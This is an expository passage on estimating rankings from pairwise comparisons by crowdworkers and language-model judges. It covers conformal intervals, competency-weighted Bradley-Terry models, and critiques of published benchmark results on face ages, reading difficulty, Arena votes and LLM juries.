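A developer may want to know how people would rate a new model before anyone has voted on it. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, estimate its rating from machine judgements and use conformal prediction to put an interval around it. The method learns how wrong the judge usually is from models that people have already rated:

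1. For each of these models, compute one rating from human votes and another from the judge's verdicts.
2. Divide the difference between the two by the bootstrap standard error of the judge-based rating.
3. Sort the absolute values and pick one near the top. With 27 models and a 90% target, it is the 26th smallest.
4. Multiply the new model's own standard error by this number to get the half-width of its interval.

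A bootstrap alone would give intervals that are too narrow, because the judge's biases are the same in every resample. Conformal intervals account for those biases and don't require normal errors or a correct Bradley-Terry model. They do require the new model to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the judge's error on it is like a random draw from the same collection as the judge's errors on the old models.

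Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges on 55 models. They split the models at random five times, each time using 27 to set the intervals and 28 to check them. They fitted the judge-based ratings in two ways, one using only wins, ties and losses, and the other using win probabilities based on the size of the judge's score difference. One unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

| Data for the fit | Coverage, target 90% | Median width in Elo points |
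|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses | 88.6–97.9% | 132–261 |
| Win probabilities | 92.1–96.4% | 74–143 |

Plain verdicts exaggerated the strength of strong models and the weakness of weak ones, so the intervals had to be wide enough to cover this distortion. Using probabilities instead removed most of it.

Coverage dropped when the new models came from a different setting. With the multiplier from the original data, coverage was 71.2% on a newer Arena collection and 82.4% on a French one. Recomputing the multiplier from human ratings in the new setting raised these figures to 94.0% and 94.6%. In a separate test on models that joined Arena after a cutoff date, intervals based on probabilities covered 93.0% of the human ratings, while those based on plain verdicts covered 77.8%. These are averages over models, and coverage can be lower for a particular group. Even with probabilities, the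 judges rated the strongest quarter of models 24 points too low on average.

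## Checking estimates against real comparisons

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary over repeated datasets from the same kind of workers, not whether the fitted rewards reflect the property the workers were supposed to judge. Testing that requires information from outside the fit, and no available source can test it completely.

### What can stand in for the truth

The best substitute for the unknown true rewards is an outside measurement. If workers judge which of two faces is older, the analyst can compare the fitted ranking with the people's real ages. But the workers saw only photographs, and some people look older than they are. Even a perfect estimate of how old each face looks would not reproduce the ranking by age, so poor agreement doesn't necessarily indicate estimation error. These tests also usually check only the order of the items, not the size of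 the gaps between their rewards.

With any dataset, the analyst can hold out some of the comparisons, say 10%, fit the model to the rest, and test its predictions on the held-out answers. This can test the competencies as well, but only if the score uses the predicted probabilities. Suppose half the crowd are perfect workers and half are spammers, and two items differ by 2. A pooled fit predicts that any worker picks the better item 69% of the time, while a joint fit predicts 88% for the perfect workers and 50% for the spammers. Both fits predict the same winner, so both get 69% of the held-out answers right. But the average log-likelihood per answer is −0.62 for the pooled fit and −0.53 for the joint fit. Held-out data can't reveal a mistake that the workers share, because the held-out answers contain it too.

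When the workers are language models, the usual reference is a ranking from human votes. That ranking is an estimate with sampling error, and it averages over people who may want different things.

Workers' true competencies are almost never known. If workers compare people whose ages are known, one can count how often each worker picked the older person, but a worker who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 70% and 90% on 60 comparisons. The score also depends on how hard that worker's pairs were.

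### Face ages and reading difficulty

Two crowdsourced datasets with outside measurements have become the usual test cases.

| | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Workers | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Comparisons per item | 55 | 50 |
| Comparisons per worker | 61 | 19 |
| Outside measurement | Age in years | Standard reading level |

Shejole and colleagues ran eight methods on both. The table gives Kendall's tau and the share of pairs in the right order.

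| Method | Faces, tau | Faces, pairs | Reading, tau | Reading, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | 0.5582 | 78.0% | 0.2892 | 65.2% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 0.5754 | 79.0% | 0.3407 | 68.0% |
| BARP | 0.5769 | 79.1% | 0.3435 | 68.2% |
| FactorBT | 0.5785 | 79.2% | 0.3676 | 69.5% |
| Slope model, normal noise | 0.5786 | 79.2% | 0.3643 | 69.3% |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 79.2% | 0.3779 | 70.0% |
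| Slope model, gradient descent | 0.5793 | 79.2% | 0.3688 | 69.5% |
| BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 79.2% | 0.3698 | 69.6% |

Every method that models the workers does slightly better than the pooled fit on both datasets. BoRaEM puts an extra 0.2% of pairs in the right order on faces, and Crowd-BT gains 2 percentage points on reading difficulty.

The scores come without confidence intervals. By a normal approximation, a new sample of faces would typically change any one method's tau by about 0.004, and a new sample of texts would change it by about 0.026. Differences between methods on the same items vary less between samples. Still, the 0.0002 gap between the top two methods on faces is no reason to prefer either, especially since both fit the same model. Crowd-BT's lead of 0.008 over BoRaEM on reading is weak evidence that the flip model suits those workers better.

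### Why the gains are small

Gold questions had already been used to remove the worst workers from the face data. The remaining workers were probably similar in competency, so weighting them by competency could improve the estimates only a little.

Tau also understates the improvement, because most of the distance to a perfect score is unrelated to competency. If the face rewards have a standard deviation between 1 and 2, a normal approximation puts the pooled fit's tau at about 0.6 even with unlimited comparisons. The remaining shortfall comes from people who look older or younger than they are. Under the same assumptions, a pooled fit would need 10% to 30% more comparisons to achieve the same gain of 0.004. Avoiding those extra comparisons would be useful in a large study, although the gain barely changes the ranking here.

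The gain on reading difficulty is nine times as large. The original study of that dataset doesn't specify how it dealt with spammers, so more of them may remain. Workers made an average of 19 comparisons each, close to the 18 at which weighting starts to help when competencies are uniform on [0, 1]. The gain therefore suggests that competencies varied more than that, or that a few workers made many comparisons and their competencies were easy to estimate.

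Shejole and colleagues attribute the low scores on reading to the small dataset and the subjectivity of the task. Dataset size can't explain much, since each text took part in nearly as many comparisons as each face. Ties explain a little, since many texts share a reading level, so even a perfect ranking would have a tau of about 0.94. The task itself is the likelier cause, either because workers found it hard or because their idea of difficulty differs from the official levels.

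### Adding bad workers on purpose

Since the real crowds contain an unknown number of poor workers, Shejole and colleagues also added artificial ones. They added between one and eight for every ten real workers, so the artificial workers made up at most 44% of the enlarged crowd. In three separate tests, the added workers chose at random, always favoured one side, or acted as adversaries who gave inverted or misleading answers. A fourth test mixed the three types equally. Each added worker made as many comparisons, on average, as a real one, and the results are averages over ten random draws of the added workers.

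The slope fits, including BoRaEM, performed best on the face data as the share of bad workers rose to 44%. Crowd-BT and FactorBT came next, while the pooled fit, BARP and Rank Centrality got much worse. If the face rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the small-gap formulas give a rough prediction of how much worse a pooled fit should do. This prediction is not one of the study's results, and it assumes that an adversary's competency is exactly the opposite of a typical real worker's.

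| Added workers, 44% of the crowd | Variance of the pooled rewards | Predicted tau, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 0.58 |
| Random or always one side | 1.8 times | 0.55 |
| Equal mix of the three types | 3.3 times | 0.50 |
| Adversaries | 45 times | 0.22 |

Random clickers do limited damage because they leave the real workers' comparisons intact, while adversaries cancel those comparisons out. Adversaries who knew the ages and always picked the younger person would do even more damage, because the real workers would then have to be right more than 90% of the time on a pair for the majority to favour the older face.

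On the reading data, Shejole and colleagues list FactorBT among the robust methods when they measure tau, but among the badly affected ones when they measure accuracy. These classifications can't both be right, because the two measures rise and fall together almost exactly.

These tests add simulated workers to real data. The real workers may break the model's assumptions, but most of the simulated ones satisfy them. The simulated workers are also easy to identify on the face data, because each makes about 61 comparisons, which gives a spammer's competency a standard error of about 0.18. A real spammer who answers only ten questions would be much harder to detect, as would a group of workers who copy one another.

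### Machine judges against human rankings

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, ten language-model judges compared the responses of 20 models from Chatbot Arena. The joint fit's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with a Bradley-Terry ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for the pooled fit.

Spearman's correlation for K items is 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. With 20 models, the two correlations correspond to Σd² of 6 and 40. Three swaps of neighbouring models would give the first. The pooled ranking has more and larger displacements, but the whole comparison depends on differences of a few places in a single list.

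Some of those ranks are close to chance. The joint fit ranks GPT-4 first, as most people did at the time, while the pooled fit ranks it third, behind two Claude models. But the joint fit's rewards for these three models are 0.728, 0.725 and 0.701, with intervals of about ±0.21. The joint fit therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 was best, though it removes the pooled fit's larger gap in favor of the Claude models.

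A correlation above 0.99 also requires items that are far apart in quality. The Arena list runs from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, an early model with no instruction training. On another benchmark with only five models, equally far apart, the joint and pooled fits both reproduced the published order exactly, so that test couldn't distinguish them. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source framework for testing language-model judges, used 20 recent models much closer in quality. Its prompted judges reached Spearman correlations of only 0.67 to 0.78 with the human ranking. The interval for the best judge ran from 0.47 to 0.92, far wider than the difference between 0.97 and 0.9955.

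*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* reports correlations of 0.92 and 0.83 for the mixed panel of six weak judges and two strong ones. These are weaker evidence of accuracy because the reference was the joint model's own fit to the full data. If that model is biased, for example toward long answers, the reference has the same bias.

With nearly all the judges included, the choice between the joint and pooled fits made little difference, and no model's rank changed by more than four places. Weighting matters most when weak judges dominate the panel, as the variance formulas predict.

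The same study estimates competencies for 20 judges on two separate benchmarks, which allows an indirect check on the estimates. The published values for the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.85, but some judges differ greatly between them. Llama 4 Scout has a competency of 0.09 on one benchmark and 0.80 on the other, and Mixtral has 0.79 and 0.12. An analyst who used competencies from one benchmark on the other would have given both of these judges badly wrong weights. Similar estimates across tasks wouldn't prove that the estimates are correct, because a judge can apply the same bias to every task.

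### Juries of language models

*Who can we trust?* tests estimates against human scores that were not used in the fit. Eight small open-weight models compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles and six responses to each of 60 dialogues. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human scores for each dataset, averaged over four criteria.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, plain choices | 0.473 | 0.573 |
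| Slope model, plain choices | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| Crowd-BT, plain choices | 0.484 | Not tested |
| Pooled, probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Slope model, probabilities | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| Each judge calibrated on human scores, then pooled | 0.502 | 0.584 |

Modelling competency adds 0.01 to 0.03 in each case, and does slightly better than calibrating every judge on human scores. The significance tests compare the methods with a simple average of win probabilities, not with the pooled Bradley-Terry fit, so they don't show whether these smaller gains are significant. The gains also vary by criterion. On summaries, weighting raises the correlation for coherence from 0.54 to 0.57 but slightly lowers it for factual consistency.

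The table suggests that the slope model scores higher than Crowd-BT because it uses the judges' probabilities. Crowd-BT accepts only plain choices, and the slope model does no better than Crowd-BT when it is also limited to them. *Who can we trust?* instead attributes Crowd-BT's lower score to the way it models reliability.

Adding seven weaker judges to the best one, Gemma 2 9B, gained almost nothing, even with the estimated weights. Gemma alone reached 0.504 on summaries, against 0.505 for the weighted jury, and it beat the jury on coherence, 0.61 to 0.57. A jury is still the safer choice for someone without human scores, who wouldn't know which judge to pick.

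In the dialogue data, as in the earlier finding, competency correlates more strongly with consistency (0.93) than with agreement with people (0.67). However, for one criterion the average rate of cycles was 0.44, above the maximum of 0.40 for six responses with one verdict per pair, which can form at most 8 cycles among 20 triples. The rate can exceed that maximum only if it counts the two presentation orders separately, so the consistency measure partly reflects position bias.

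### Poor judgement or different taste

The main objection to competency models is that a competent worker may disagree with the fitted ranking, either because their tastes differ or because the other workers are wrong.

In the face and reading datasets, giving less weight to the workers who disagreed raised the estimates' agreement with real ages and reading levels. If those workers had usually been right, agreement would have fallen. This supports down-weighting on average for tasks with a known answer, but it doesn't show that every low competency estimate was correct.

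Of the seven datasets that Burrell and Schoenebeck examined, only the bird images clearly had a distinct minority of experts who were more accurate than the other workers. A joint fit can find such experts if the majority's mistakes are independent.

Accuracy depended strongly on the correct answer for the bird images, but the difference was only 6.5 percentage points for film reviews. In four of the seven datasets, some tasks were also harder than others with the same correct answer. The equivalent for comparisons would be a worker who distinguishes easy texts well and hard ones poorly.

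Such variation matters less for the ranking if every item is compared under a similar mix of conditions. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* let each judge's competency vary with question length. The judges differed in how length affected their competency, but no model moved more than one place in the ranking. *Who can we trust?* gave each judge a separate competency for each criterion, which improved the average correlation by only about 0.002.

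Differences in taste are harder to dismiss, because no outside measurement can settle them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. It reports that most of these votes cancel out against opposing votes on the same pair of models, but it gives the share as nearly two thirds in one place and 72% in another.

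The fact that 72% of votes cancel out is, on its own, poor evidence that voters' tastes vary. If a share p of voters prefers the more popular model, each opposing vote cancels one of theirs, so 2(1 − p) of all votes cancel. A cancelled share of 72% therefore means an average split of 64 to 36. A reward gap of 0.58 would produce that split even if every voter had the same tastes.

When Moondra and colleagues fit a ranking to each language separately, the fitted gaps between models become much wider, and Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, comes last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Random groups of votes give much smaller gaps. But some language groups have as few as 50 votes, fewer than the 51 free rewards for 52 models. Maximum likelihood exaggerates gaps in such small samples, so the random groups are a fair control only if they are equally small. The researchers also score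 each ranking on the votes used to fit it, although held-out votes would be a fairer test.

The proposed remedy is a small portfolio of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winner a high enough probability, and five rankings together cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single global ranking. This coverage doesn't show that voters fall into five groups, because a ranking with wide gaps and its exact reverse would together cover every vote even if everyone voted at random.

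Differences between languages may also reflect the quality of the responses rather than voters' tastes. A model may write worse Arabic than English, in which case both groups of voters are right about the responses they saw. The Arena data don't identify voters, so researchers can't use them to separate a person's stable preferences from their inconsistency.

When the data identify workers, the analyst can check whether each worker's answers are consistent. A worker who guesses will contradict their earlier answers on half of repeated pairs and produce a cycle in about a quarter of triples. A worker with unusual but stable tastes will do neither, though both may get the same low competency. Consistent dissenters are a reason to fit a second set of rewards, or at least to ask what they are responding to. Machine judges may also dissent in this way, since their individual verdicts often differ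 from human votes. Lushtaku and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their prompted judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 prompts themselves, they scored only 0.2.

### Errors that judges share

Self-consistency can't reveal an error that several judges share, and a competency model can make such an error slightly worse. Suppose five judges each perceive the true reward plus an error with the same spread, and three of them, perhaps models from the same family, have the same error. All five are equally accurate. With unlimited comparisons and small gaps, the slope model gives the two independent judges only 0.69 times the competency of the other three, because those three perceive the same rewards and so pull the fit toward them. The fitted rewards have a correlation of 0.81 with the true rewards, compared with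 0.83 for a pooled fit. Treating the three as a single judge would give 0.87.

Which judges are on the panel matters more here than how they are weighted. Adding two judges with the shared error lowers the pooled correlation to 0.80, while adding two with independent errors raises it to 0.89. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* recommends panels that span several model families, which helps only to the extent that the families don't share training data and judging tendencies.

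People can share errors as well. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite earlier work that found a network of crowdworkers who talk to one another about their tasks. A few gold questions can reveal a mistake that spreads this way if they include pairs where the suspected bias favors the wrong answer. To test for a bias toward longer responses, for example, the analyst needs pairs in which the shorter response is known to be better.
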